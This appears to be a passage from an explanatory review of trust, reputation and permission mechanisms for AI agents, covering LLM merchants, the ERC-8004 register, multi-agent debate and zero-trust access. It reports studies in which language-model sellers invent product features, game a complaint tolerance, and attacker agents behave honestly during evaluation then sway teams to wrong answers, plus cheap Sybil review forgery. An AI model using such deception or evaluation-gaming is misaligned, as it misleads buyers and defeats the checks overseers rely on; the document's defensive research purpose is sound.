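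The researchers next sent the sellers messages about financial pressure. Warrants reduced the number of fakes from 7.4 to none when the message announced higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1 when it described an urgent loan payment. Warrants made little difference when the message warned of a price war, reducing fakes from 9.8 to 8. These numbers varied widely between runs. Cheating was also much rarer in all the pressure tests than in the earlier runs without warrants, so the tests don't show that financial pressure makes sellers cheat more.

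### Penalties based on complaints

Many marketplaces can't check whether a seller's claims are true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty for such marketplaces that uses only customer complaints. The merchants in the study were language models that wrote product listings and often invented attractive features. Even when told to be honest, models competing for sales had fabrication rates of 63 to 80%. Language models acting as buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing of the same product at least 80% of the time.

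Complaints are an imperfect signal because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake and misled ones often say nothing. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. Their penalty, CARP, accounts for both problems. Let *D* be the merchant's complaint rate and *r* its reputation, from 0 to 1. When *D* is above a tolerance τ (tau), the merchant loses

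*c* × (1 + λ × *r*) × (*D* − τ)

of its reputation, where *c* sets the overall severity and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty grows with reputation. Below the tolerance there is no penalty, and reputation gradually recovers. A merchant with a lower reputation sells less.

In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A merchant with a 5% complaint rate would lose nothing. At a 15% complaint rate, a merchant with a perfect reputation would lose about 1.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0.5, whereas the beta estimate penalizes merchants less if they have a long good record. However, a λ of 3.6 assumes that misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about the least trusted sellers as about the most trusted, and the platform can't observe this difference.

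Yang and colleagues tested CARP with four language models and product data from 3,350 brands. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta system and 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints. Without the tolerance, they would have lost 11% of their sales under CARP. CARP had the best overall result for every model, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

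The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, their prompts also included a note saying that their latest change was hurting sales and that they should reverse it. A version of the note that stayed in the prompt lowered fabrication rates by about 60 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 34 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

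Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But the note also told them what to do, and the experiment didn't give the same instruction to merchants whose reputation hadn't fallen. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from merchants obeying the note. The main comparison also tested every penalty on merchants that received the note, so CARP's results may be worse in a market where merchants' owners can remove the note.

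A merchant that knows about the tolerance could try to keep its lying just below it. If it did this perfectly, it would mislead only about 2% of buyers. Language models instructed to try this lied too much and lost their reputation, but still misled 24 to 35% of buyers. The beta system limited the harm to a similar level, so CARP had no clear advantage against this attack. The penalty would stop working if misled buyers complained barely more often than satisfied ones.

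CARP doesn't address re-entry, and Yang and colleagues leave collusion to future work. In their simulation, only real customers filed complaints, but in an open market a merchant could file false ones to push an honest rival above the tolerance.

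## A public reputation register for AI agents

Kerr and Cohen's simulated markets had an operator that could keep the scores, charge for new accounts or ban cheats. AI agents from different companies often share no operator. The technical standard *ERC-8004* instead gives them a public register where any agent can look up another and read what others have reported about it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August, and the register went live in January 2026.

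The register runs on *blockchains*, databases that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, everyone can read the entries, and nobody can delete them. People and agents use a blockchain through *wallets*, which work like bank accounts but have a secret key instead of a name. One person can create any number of wallets for free.

### How the registers work

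ERC-8004 has three parts:

- The *identity register* gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The *reputation register* stores reviews. Each review contains a number, up to two labels such as "quality" or "uptime", and an optional link to evidence.
- The *validation register* is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and loses a deposit for reporting falsely.

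The official version still lacks the third part because its developers withdrew it for further work, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy.

Any wallet can review any agent, except the wallets of the agent's owner and of operators the owner has authorised. A reviewer doesn't have to register or pay, or to have dealt with the agent. The first draft, unlike the version now in use, let customers review an agent only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted the job. That rule would have kept out slander by strangers, but an owner could still have authorised its own spare wallets to praise the agent. In a later draft that kept the rule, Ethereum's developers acknowledged that Sybil identities (many identities controlled by one party) could still inflate reputations.

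Suppose a purchasing agent needs a translator. It searches the identity register, reads a candidate's file, asks for the average of the candidate's reviews and decides whether to pay in advance. After the job, it can leave its own review and cite the payment. The register has no official score, so the purchasing agent must choose whose reviews to include in the average. It can include everyone's, but the standard's developers advise against this because of Sybil identities. They intended reviews mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as ordering a pizza, and independent validation for high-stakes tasks, such as a medical diagnosis.

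### What the registers contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review from launch to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two newer blockchains that charge lower fees.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
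| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewed agents left with no valid reviews without the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. Xiong and colleagues describe the services in the second row as live, but they counted every service listed in a valid file, so the share that worked may be even lower.

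Reviewers also rated placeholders. Of the reviewed agents on Base, 41% had no link to a file at the end of the study, so it is unclear what their reviews were about. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. Some reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers looked for any digital-dollar payment of the type these agents use, but only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made one to anyone.

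The numbers in the reviews also have no common scale. Reviewers used them for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and an agent's revenue in dollars. An agent with a rating of 80 and reported revenue of $1,640 would average 860. Filtering by label helps only partly, since reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for ratings both out of 5 and out of 100. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the register, combines reviews under five standard labels, but reviewers can use others.

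### Tracing reviewers to a shared funder

A new wallet can't pay fees until somebody sends it currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's funding back to the first wallet that sent the reviewer money, then to the first wallet that funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains.

A shared funding source is only circumstantial evidence of Sybil identities. Cryptocurrency exchanges pay many unrelated customers from the same wallets, and Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding those wallets. A company that sets up wallets for its customers could also make those customers look like Sybil identities.

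On Base, 770 reviews cited a payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for reviews without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment doesn't make a review more credible, since nobody verifies the claim. But the researchers traced the payments cited in more than 600 of the reviews from flagged reviewers to real transfers, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow account. The reviewers may have been genuine customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, or one owner paying itself.

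The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, 74% of the chain's total. On Base, one operator used an automated program to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. The main method can flag honest reviewers, and it can also miss Sybil identities because it leaves out wallets that a program funded.

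Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73% of their reviews, which would lower the score of any agent that other reviewers rated above 70. A large batch of automatic reviews can therefore damage an agent's reputation even if nobody intends it to.

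### What it costs to pass 90

Suppose a buyer trusts agents whose average is at least 90, and reviews can range from 0 to 100. An agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, which is below 90. If its owner adds *k* reviews of 100, the average reaches 90 when

(*n* × *m* + 100 × *k*) / (*n* + *k*) = 90,

which gives *k* = *n* × (90 − *m*) / 10, rounded up. An agent with four reviews averaging 88 needs one more review, and an agent with four averaging 80 needs four.

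Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. These calculations cover only labels that reviewers seemed to use with a 0-to-100 scale. The median fee for a review was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

The actual register is even easier to manipulate because it doesn't enforce that scale. The agent with four reviews averaging 80 can reach 90 with a single review of 130. Slander works the same way. The most reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

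Limiting reviews to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent such extremes, but slander would still be cheaper than praise. A review of 0 is 90 points below the buyer's threshold and a review of 100 is 10 points above it, so the bad review has nine times the effect. On Base, a competitor could push the most reviewed agent below 90 with 171 zeros, for $0.46. Lifting an agent with as many reviews from 80.1 to 90 would take 1,537 perfect reviews and cost $4.15. The victim can reply to the bad reviews but can't remove them.

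Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of forgery with the money at stake. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of one review. The mean was $16.74, about 6,200 times that cost.

According to a footnote and an appendix, these figures cover only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could link to a single agent, and they exclude payments to shared wallets or through escrow. The median is also based on the total each agent received during the study, whereas a thief would care about how much the next customer might pay in advance. Forging a review cost far less than $0.70, but $0.70 is still a poor reward for fraud, so most of the reviews on Base were probably not attempts to rob paying customers.

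The figures don't show whether anyone relied on the scores. Reading the register is free and leaves no entry on the blockchain, so the researchers couldn't count the readers. They leave the effects of manipulation to future work. In the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% of agents had no recorded clients and that agents rarely reviewed one another. A commenter on the post pointed out that agents may be working together without recording it in the register. Singh writes that real systems already read the register, but gives no example of a deal that depended on a score. None of these sources documents an agent that accepted, refused or changed a deal because of its partner's reviews.

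### The cost of cheap identities

If agents can easily take new identities, other agents have reason to distrust every newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved a version of this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, each player in a large population meets a random partner every round. Both gain if they cooperate, but each can gain more by cheating. Players can see the record attached to a partner's name, and anyone can take a new name for free.

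If players trusted newcomers, a cheat could change its name after every round and never suffer for cheating. Established players therefore have to treat newcomers badly for a while, and newcomers have to put up with it to earn a good record. Friedman and Resnick, who call this "paying dues", proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one with dues.

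To deter cheating, the dues that newcomers pay, in fees or missed income, must at least equal what a player could gain by cheating and rejoining under a new name. If a seller can steal $500 and rejoin, as in the re-entry attacks on simulated marketplaces, a new seller must first lose at least $500. Honest newcomers bear this loss too.

Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives to dues, both already suggested for marketplaces, an entry fee and a single permanent identity. They add that cryptography can stop even the issuer from learning which identity belongs to whom. For AI agents, the issuer would have to issue identities to owners rather than to individual agents, since one owner can run thousands of agents.

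Under ERC-8004, a newcomer can get a good reputation without earning it, either by forging a record with Sybil identities or by buying an old identity. Singh notes that owners can sell an agent's identity together with its reviews, so customers should check whether an agent's owner has changed since the agent earned its reputation.

### Scores that Sybil identities cannot raise

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman examined which scoring rules can resist forged records. They drew agents as points and favourable reports as arrows between them. A rule is *symmetric* if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on who the agents are. For example, a plain average of everyone's reviews is symmetric.

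No useful symmetric rule can resist Sybil (fake) identities. An attacker can copy the whole network by creating a fake agent for every real one and a fake report for every real report. The copy includes a fake version of the best-rated agent, with the same pattern of reports around it. A symmetric rule must give both agents the same score, so the attacker controls an agent with the top score.

The attack fails if the scores start from somebody the buyer already trusts. Suppose the buyer gives each reviewer it knows a limited amount of trust, and reviewers can pass trust on to others. An agent's score is the most trust that can reach it from the buyer, like water through a network of pipes. If the buyer trusts an attacker with 4 units and the attacker creates a thousand identities that praise one another, none of them can score above 4, because all the trust they receive has to come through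 the attacker.

This rule ignores negative reviews, so strangers can't lower anyone's score with false ones. But an attacker can still harm a competitor by withdrawing its own support. Suppose the buyer trusts an honest reviewer with 5 units and the attacker with 4, and each can pass 3 units to a seller. The seller scores 6 and the attacker scores 4. If the attacker stops supporting the seller, the seller's score drops to 3, below the attacker's.

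Cheng and Friedman score each agent using only the strongest single chain from the buyer to that agent. The seller then scores 3 whether or not the attacker supports it. If the seller's only good chain ran through the attacker, the seller could not have outranked the attacker. The drawback is that a second, independent recommendation adds nothing to the score.

Both rules give a score of zero to an honest agent that has no connection to the buyer, so newcomers still have to earn trust. Different buyers can also reach different scores for the same agent. ERC-8004 could support a rule like this because buyers choose which reviewers to include. But Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for judging reviewers didn't exist yet, though the standard's developers expected others to build them.

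*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes a system that uses more information about each agent. The system passes reputation from agents to those they hire, and passes on more when the job matches the hiring agent's expertise. Agents also receive some reputation from their published work and from outside evidence, and paid jobs count more than other interactions. Copying the network would therefore not be enough to copy an agent's score.

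Seliuchenko, who works at the agent company Robutler, tested this with 50 simulated agents in eight fields. Ten searches each returned five agents, and 78% of those agents were in the right field. That share didn't change when two finance agents boosted each other and made many calls to well-connected agents, or when an attacker passed reputation through an innocent intermediary. It fell to 74% when two medical agents attacked within their own field, and rose to 80% when five finance agents boosted one another in a ring.

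These changes are small, since 4 percentage points is only two results out of 50. But a malicious medical agent counted as a correct result in a medical search, so the measure can stay high even if an attack succeeds. Seliuchenko also reports that malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%, which is more relevant. However, no attack used more than five agents, while one operator on Base used 80 wallets. TrustFlow can lower an agent's reputation when others report it for misconduct, but in the tests, only malicious agents were reported, so the results don't show how well it resists false reports.

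### When dishonest ratings still help

A buyer may still learn something from a group of reviewers that includes many liars. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much information remains under the most harmful attack possible. In its model, each reviewer reports whether something is good or bad, and the two are equally likely. Honest reviewers always tell the truth, while attackers choose when to lie.

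Suppose first that the buyer never finds out which reports were true. If 30% of reviewers are honest and the attackers always lie, 70% of reports are false, so the buyer can be right 70% of the time by believing the opposite of each report. The attackers do more harm by telling the truth 2/7 of the time. Then half of all reports are true (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5), and the buyer can do no better than chance by using them. Attackers can make the reports useless in this way whenever honest reviewers are at most half of the total.

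The buyer is much better off if it can check each report afterwards and the reviewers keep their identities. After *n* reports, a reviewer has one of 2ⁿ possible sequences of truths and lies. To make the reports worthless, the attackers have to make every sequence equally common, so that the buyer can't use a reviewer's past reports to predict whether its next one will be true. But every honest reviewer has the same all-true sequence. If more than 1 in 2ⁿ reviewers are honest, that sequence will always be too common, and the reports will contain some information. With five reports each, only slightly more than 1 in 32 reviewers, or about 3%, need to be honest.

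The reports may still carry little information. If half the reviewers are honest, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 1.5 bits from five reports under the worst attack, compared with 5 bits if everyone told the truth. Attackers that are honest at first and then always lie do less harm, leaving 4 bits. This calculation assumes that the buyer knows the attackers' strategy, including when they will start to lie. A buyer without that knowledge could lose far more, which is consistent with the success of the con-man attack.

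On Base, 9.4% of reviewers were not flagged. Even if they were the only honest reviewers, the reports would contain some information if buyers could check four from each reviewer, because 9.4% is above the threshold of 1 in 16. But an attacker can use a new wallet for every report, which leaves buyers no record to check. The threshold then returns to one half, and because wallets are free, attackers can easily outnumber honest reviewers.

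### Repairing the register

Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to ERC-8004, none of which they tested. Some are simple, such as a standard test for telling a working agent from a placeholder, and a fixed unit and range for each label. They also suggest limiting each reviewer's influence on a score, since one reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times.

They would also replace the average with a median, or leave out the most extreme reviews. One absurd number could no longer determine a score, but the attacker could forge more reviews. Controlling the median takes roughly as many forged reviews as there are honest ones, which would cost about $4.20 on Base for the most reviewed agent.

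Another proposal would require each review to include evidence of a payment or a completed task. A stranger would then have to buy something before slandering an agent. Owners could still praise their own agents cheaply by paying them from another wallet and getting the money back, minus fees. If a marketplace kept 5%, a fake $10 sale would cost the owner 50 cents.

Xiong and colleagues also want to treat reviewers with the same funder as one reviewer, and to stop an owner's group of wallets from reviewing its agents. This would have neutralised the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain. An attacker who knew the rule could fund each wallet from a different source, perhaps a different exchange. Honest reviewers who funded their wallets through the same exchange might have to share a single vote.

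Their most general proposal is that the cost of changing a score should grow with the amount of money that depends on it. Reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputed their review, although somebody would have to judge the disputes. The deposit is also hard to set because many buyers can rely on the same public score. If a forged score costs $5 and each buyer risks at most $5 on it, no single theft makes a profit, but ten buyers could lose $50 between them.

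## Teams of agents that weigh each other's answers by track record

When all the agents in a team answer the same question, their owner can judge them by comparing their answers and mixing in questions with known answers. This is easier than judging reviews in a public register, which buyers can seldom check. In such a team, caution means giving another agent's answer little weight, and the trust score sets that weight.

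The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 94% of the time. If one of the five instead always votes for the wrong answer, the majority's accuracy falls to 82%. Giving that agent a weight of zero and settling ties with a coin toss raises accuracy to 90%.

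### How one agent wins over a team

In *multi-agent debate*, agents discuss a question before they vote. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasons over several rounds and may revise its own. Agents can correct one another this way, but a wrong agent can also change the others' votes.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested this with teams of language-model agents, usually six, that answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One agent was an attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer throughout. In one example, the team had to choose a tool for sending a text message and checking an account balance. All five honest agents initially chose "SMS_v2", but the attacker argued that this was a decoy and the real tool was "petFood". The agents could communicate only through a central member, which switched to "petFood"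 in the first round of discussion. The other four switched in the second round, and the team kept the wrong answer through the final round.

The paper explains such cases with a model that sociologists developed for human groups. An agent's belief is the probability it gives to an answer, and after each round

new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × colleagues' average belief].

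Here γ (gamma) measures how firmly the agent holds to its first answer, and α (alpha) measures how slowly it moves from its current one. The weights in the average of its colleagues' answers add up to 1, and a trust score changes these weights.

Suppose γ is 0.1, α is 0.5, and every agent hears every other. Five honest agents start out certain of the right answer, and one attacker never changes its belief in a wrong one. If each honest agent gives all five colleagues a weight of 0.2, its belief in the right answer drops to 0.91 after one round and eventually settles at 0.53. If the attacker's weight is cut to 0.05, that belief settles at 0.82. But if γ is zero, the honest agents eventually adopt the attacker's answer whenever they give it any weight above zero, and a smaller weight only delays this. After ten rounds, their belief in the right answer would be 0.35 if the attacker's weight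 were 0.2 and 0.78 if it were 0.05.

This formula accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation in the language models' beliefs, depending on the model and the type of question, although the models didn't use it.

The weights can't protect an agent that hears only one colleague, because that colleague's weight is always 1, and this makes the centre of a team a powerful position. Abedini and colleagues measured an attack's success as the share of honest agents' answers that went from right to wrong, on questions the team got right without an attacker. This share averaged 65% for attackers at the centre, 33% when all agents heard each other, and 24% for attackers at the edge.

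A team could instead use fixed caution, telling every agent to be harder to persuade. When every agent heard from every other agent, this reduced the attack's success on everyday questions from 92% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it from 2% to 10% for GPT-OSS-120B. The increase may be because agents that resist all their colleagues also resist honest corrections.

### Weights from ten test questions

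To let agents adjust their caution to each other's trustworthiness, the team's owner scored each agent and showed the score next to that agent's messages. Abedini and colleagues tried three ways of setting the scores.

The first is a *warm-up* of ten questions with known answers. The owner weights each agent by the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a weight of 0.64, and then keeps the weights fixed. Squaring widens the gap between good and poor agents, but it also magnifies the effect of luck. An agent that is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer answers right, for a weight of at most 0.36, and an 11% chance of a perfect score, for a weight of 1.

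The second method, *sparse checking*, starts every agent with a weight of 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and moves an agent's weight towards 1 if the agent was right and towards 0 if it was wrong. Part of each move carries over into the next, so a single mistake has little effect but a run of mistakes lowers the weight quickly. The third method uses a warm-up, then sparse checking.

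The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The "patient" attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and attacked afterwards.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust weights | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% | 22% |
| Always wrong, sparse checking | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 12% |
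| Always wrong, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Patient, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% | 73% |
| Patient, warm-up and sparse checking | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% | 22% |

The first figure for Ministral may be too low, since the paper's detailed results for the same setting average 67%.

Against an attacker that was wrong from the start, the warm-up worked best because it lowered the attacker's weight before the real questions began. Sparse checking took longer to do so, and with MiniMax the attack succeeded more often under sparse checking than without any weights.

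These figures measure how often the attacker changed the other agents' answers, not how accurate the teams were, so they can't show whether trust weights make a team without attackers better or worse.

### When an agent changes after the test

The patient attacker succeeded 73% of the time with frozen weights, compared with 22% with no weights. On these averages, a frozen warm-up reduces the harm only if fewer than about a quarter of attackers are patient. Freezing also causes errors without any attacker, because an honest agent keeps the weight its old model earned even if its owner replaces that model after the warm-up.

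A perfect warm-up gives the attacker a weight of 1, while honest agents with 80% accuracy get 0.64. Five such agents have a combined weight of 3.2, so the attacker would lose a weighted vote. But the prompt told agents to rank their colleagues by weight and let the highest-ranked dominate the decision. This instruction probably caused much of the damage, because it let an agent with a small lead in the scores control the team.

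Continued checking corrects the weights slowly. Under the paper's update rule, the weight of an attacker that is always wrong falls from 1 to 0.61 after three checks, just below the honest agents' weights, and to zero after seven. With one question in five checked, these drops take about 15 and 35 questions. With this checking, the patient attacker did about as well, averaged over the five models, as it did against a team with no weights. Ministral and Qwen3 did better with the weights than without them, and the other three did worse.

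Sparse checking alone has no warm-up for an attacker to exploit, but Abedini and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker that behaves well at first. All three methods also score only the answer an agent gives before discussion, so an attacker could answer correctly, keep a perfect score, and then argue for the wrong answer during the discussion.

### Judging the answer as well as the record

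*MiniRep*, the system that checks an agent's current work as well as its record, addresses attackers with high weights. In the paper's example, agents are asked to find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents answer (3, −1), and three attackers with excellent records answer (3, 1). A weighted vote gives the wrong answer if each attacker has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest agent.

The system therefore adjusts the weights before each vote. A small language model, trained to recognise correct answers, estimates whether each answer is right. This estimate normally makes up three quarters of the answer's quality score, and agreement with the other answers makes up the rest. A second model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone already agrees.

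An answer whose quality is 0.3 below the median keeps about 41% of its weight, before any reduction for suspicious behaviour. An answer the system blocks keeps almost none. Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to make the same mistakes, so the system also limits how much they count together. Three such agents with equal weights count as at most 1.11 agents. The system then chooses seven of the ten agents to vote, favouring high weights and a mix of models.

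After the vote, the system updates each agent's record using the same quality scores, so it never needs the true answer. An agent's recent quality falls faster than it rises, so eight good answers after a bad one restore only about half of the loss. The system also cuts an agent's weight for the next few tasks if its answer looks suspicious.

The researchers tested teams of ten agents, three of them attackers, on 100 tasks each in maths, programming and labelling emotions in text. The agents did not discuss their answers, so the tests cover wrong votes but not persuasion. In some attacks, the attackers agreed on a wrong answer or supported it with different arguments. In others, they changed a single operation or limit in an otherwise honest answer. Two attacks, taken from research on marketplaces, began after the attackers had answered 30 tasks honestly. One used all three attackers, while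 the other used only selected ones at a time.

The table compares the system with the best of seven alternatives, including majority voting, the beta estimate and EigenTrust, a reputation rule designed for peer-to-peer networks.

| Task | Best alternative, no attack | New system, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | New system, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 59.3% (majority) | 66.8% | 54.4% (beta) | 62.0% |
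| Programming | 79.5% (majority) | 77.8% | 77.9% (EigenTrust) | 78.2% |
| Emotions, all labels correct | 21.5% (beta) | 21.8% | 19.6% (beta) | 21.2% |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.4% (majority) | 34.4% | 34.9% (beta) | 33.9% |

The clearest gain was in maths. In programming, the two methods' results under attack differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to show that either is better.

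The beta estimate weights agents by their records without checking their current answers. This limited the damage from attacks on the stricter emotions measure, where its score fell only from 21.5% to 19.6%, while majority voting fell from 18.5% to 10.7%. In maths without attackers, however, the beta estimate scored 55.3%, four points below majority voting.

The new system uses the small model's judgement before each vote, whereas the alternatives use it only afterwards, to update their records. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from remembering past behaviour rather than from checking the current answer.

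The tests also suited the system in some ways. It can flag at most three of ten agents for suspicious answers, and the tests had three attackers. Its checking models had trained on five of the seven types of attack, including both that begin with honest behaviour. But the system did well against an unfamiliar attack that altered a limit or number in the answer, scoring 69% in one maths setting where the best alternative scored 54%.

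In maths, the system beat every alternative in 55 of 56 tests when all or most of the models in the team were strong, but in only 29 of 56 when the team was weak or randomly chosen.

### Training a model to use a colleague's history

In both studies, a program outside the agents calculated the trust scores. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead trained language models to judge for themselves how much to trust each of the other agents.

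In one experiment, ordinary training did not teach a small Qwen model to weigh colleagues' answers by their track record. The model was given five past rounds in which one colleague was always right and another always wrong, followed by a new maths problem with both colleagues' reasoning. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, it scored 86.5%. It still scored 81.1% when the two colleagues swapped roles on the new problem, so it was mostly judging their reasoning and ignoring the history. When both colleagues were wrong, its score fell to 48.7%.

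Their method makes the two judgements in separate steps. The model first sees only the past rounds and names the most reliable colleague. It then receives the new question, its colleagues' answers, and its own note from the first step instead of the history. Training rewards it for naming the right colleague in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. The history doesn't include the correct answers, so the model has to work out who was right.

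In the harder test, the model had four colleagues, one who was always right and three who argued convincingly for wrong answers. On general-knowledge questions, a trained Qwen3-4B scored 70% alone, 70% when it saw its colleagues' answers without any history, and 82% with the new method. Larger models benefited without extra training. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% alone and 98% with the method.

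The gains were smaller when the colleagues were ordinary models of unequal ability. GPT-5.2 improved only from 84% alone to 87% with colleagues, probably because the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, had little knowledge that GPT-5.2 lacked.

Zhou et al. then reversed the roles, so that the agent with the perfect record was wrong and one with a bad record was right. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how often this could happen before the model would do better alone.

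| Model and questions | Alone | Trusted colleague right | Trusted colleague wrong | Break-even rate of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, general knowledge | 85.6% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, advanced science | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini, general knowledge | 80.0% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini, advanced science | 82.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% | 65% |

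The science test had only 40 questions, so those two break-even rates are rough, but the difference between the models is large. Gemini gained the most from a reliable colleague and lost the most when that colleague was wrong. GPT-5-mini lost much less, and Zhou et al. suggest that it combined the colleague's record with its own check of the answer. They warn that an attacker could exploit a model's reliance on colleagues with good records.

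### When answers can't be checked or outvoted

These experiments used questions with known answers, but in real work somebody has to find the right answer before they can score an agent. Checking a random fifth of the work takes about a fifth of the effort of checking everything, but each wrong answer then has an 80% chance of going unchecked. If an agent gives ten wrong answers, there is an 11% chance that none of them are checked.

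If nobody can supply the right answer, a model has to judge, and its judgement gets worse as the questions get harder. The trained Qwen3-4B identified the reliable colleague 97% of the time on general-knowledge questions. On advanced science, where it most needed a colleague's help, it did so only 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The experiments also gave every question the same value. When stakes vary, an agent can earn a high weight by answering routine questions correctly but still fail on important ones, like the sellers that were honest only about cheap goods. If Gemini's trusted colleague is wrong only on general-knowledge questions that matter ten times as much as the others, the break-even rate falls from 39% to about 6%.

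Voting helps only if the agents make different mistakes. If the five agents in the first example always make the same mistakes, the team is right 80% of the time instead of 94%, and no set of weights can improve on that. *MiniRep* limits the combined weight of agents that share a model. This requires knowing which model each agent runs on, and agents from other companies could misreport it.

The team also has to compare answers before anyone acts on them. It can outvote a wrong invoice total before paying the bill, but voting can't undo a password leak, even if the member that leaked it already had a weight of zero.

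## Permissions that are withdrawn when trust falls

A team of agents can outvote a member that gives wrong answers, but voting can't stop that member from misusing any access it has to files or payments. The team's owner can limit that harm by controlling what each agent has permission to do, as organisations already do for employees and computers. Many proposals for AI agents build on the approach described in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST.

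Older company networks checked users once, when they connected, so an attacker who got past that check could move from one machine to the next. Under *zero trust*, a gatekeeper program checks each request for a file or service, even one from inside the company's own network, and grants only the access that the task requires.

Despite its name, zero trust allows a trust score to influence access. Rose and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A *criteria-based* rule grants access only if the request meets every listed condition. To open a payroll file, for example, an agent might have to belong to the payroll team and run approved software. A *score-based* rule adds up weighted evidence from several sources and grants access if the total passes a threshold. An agent that falls short might still be allowed to read the file but not change it.

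A criteria-based rule is a form of fixed caution, since every agent has to meet the same conditions. A score-based rule becomes trust-adaptive if the score includes the agent's past behaviour, and the guide recommends including recent history where possible. If an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, a request for a hundredth record in one day should raise an alarm. But an attacker with that employee's login could still open some records without standing out, because the job requires opening them.

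Rose and colleagues also expect that, when an organisation first sets the criteria, weights and thresholds, the gatekeeper may refuse requests it should approve. Administrators then have to adjust the settings until normal work can continue.

### Criteria and a score together

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines the two kinds of rule in a gate between a language-model agent and its tools. In its banking example, an agent can send money only if it has a trust score of at least 0.8 and permission to check the account balance, and if the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as the user's own instructions. Permission to send the money then lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. An agent with a high score must still meet all the other conditions, so they act as floors.

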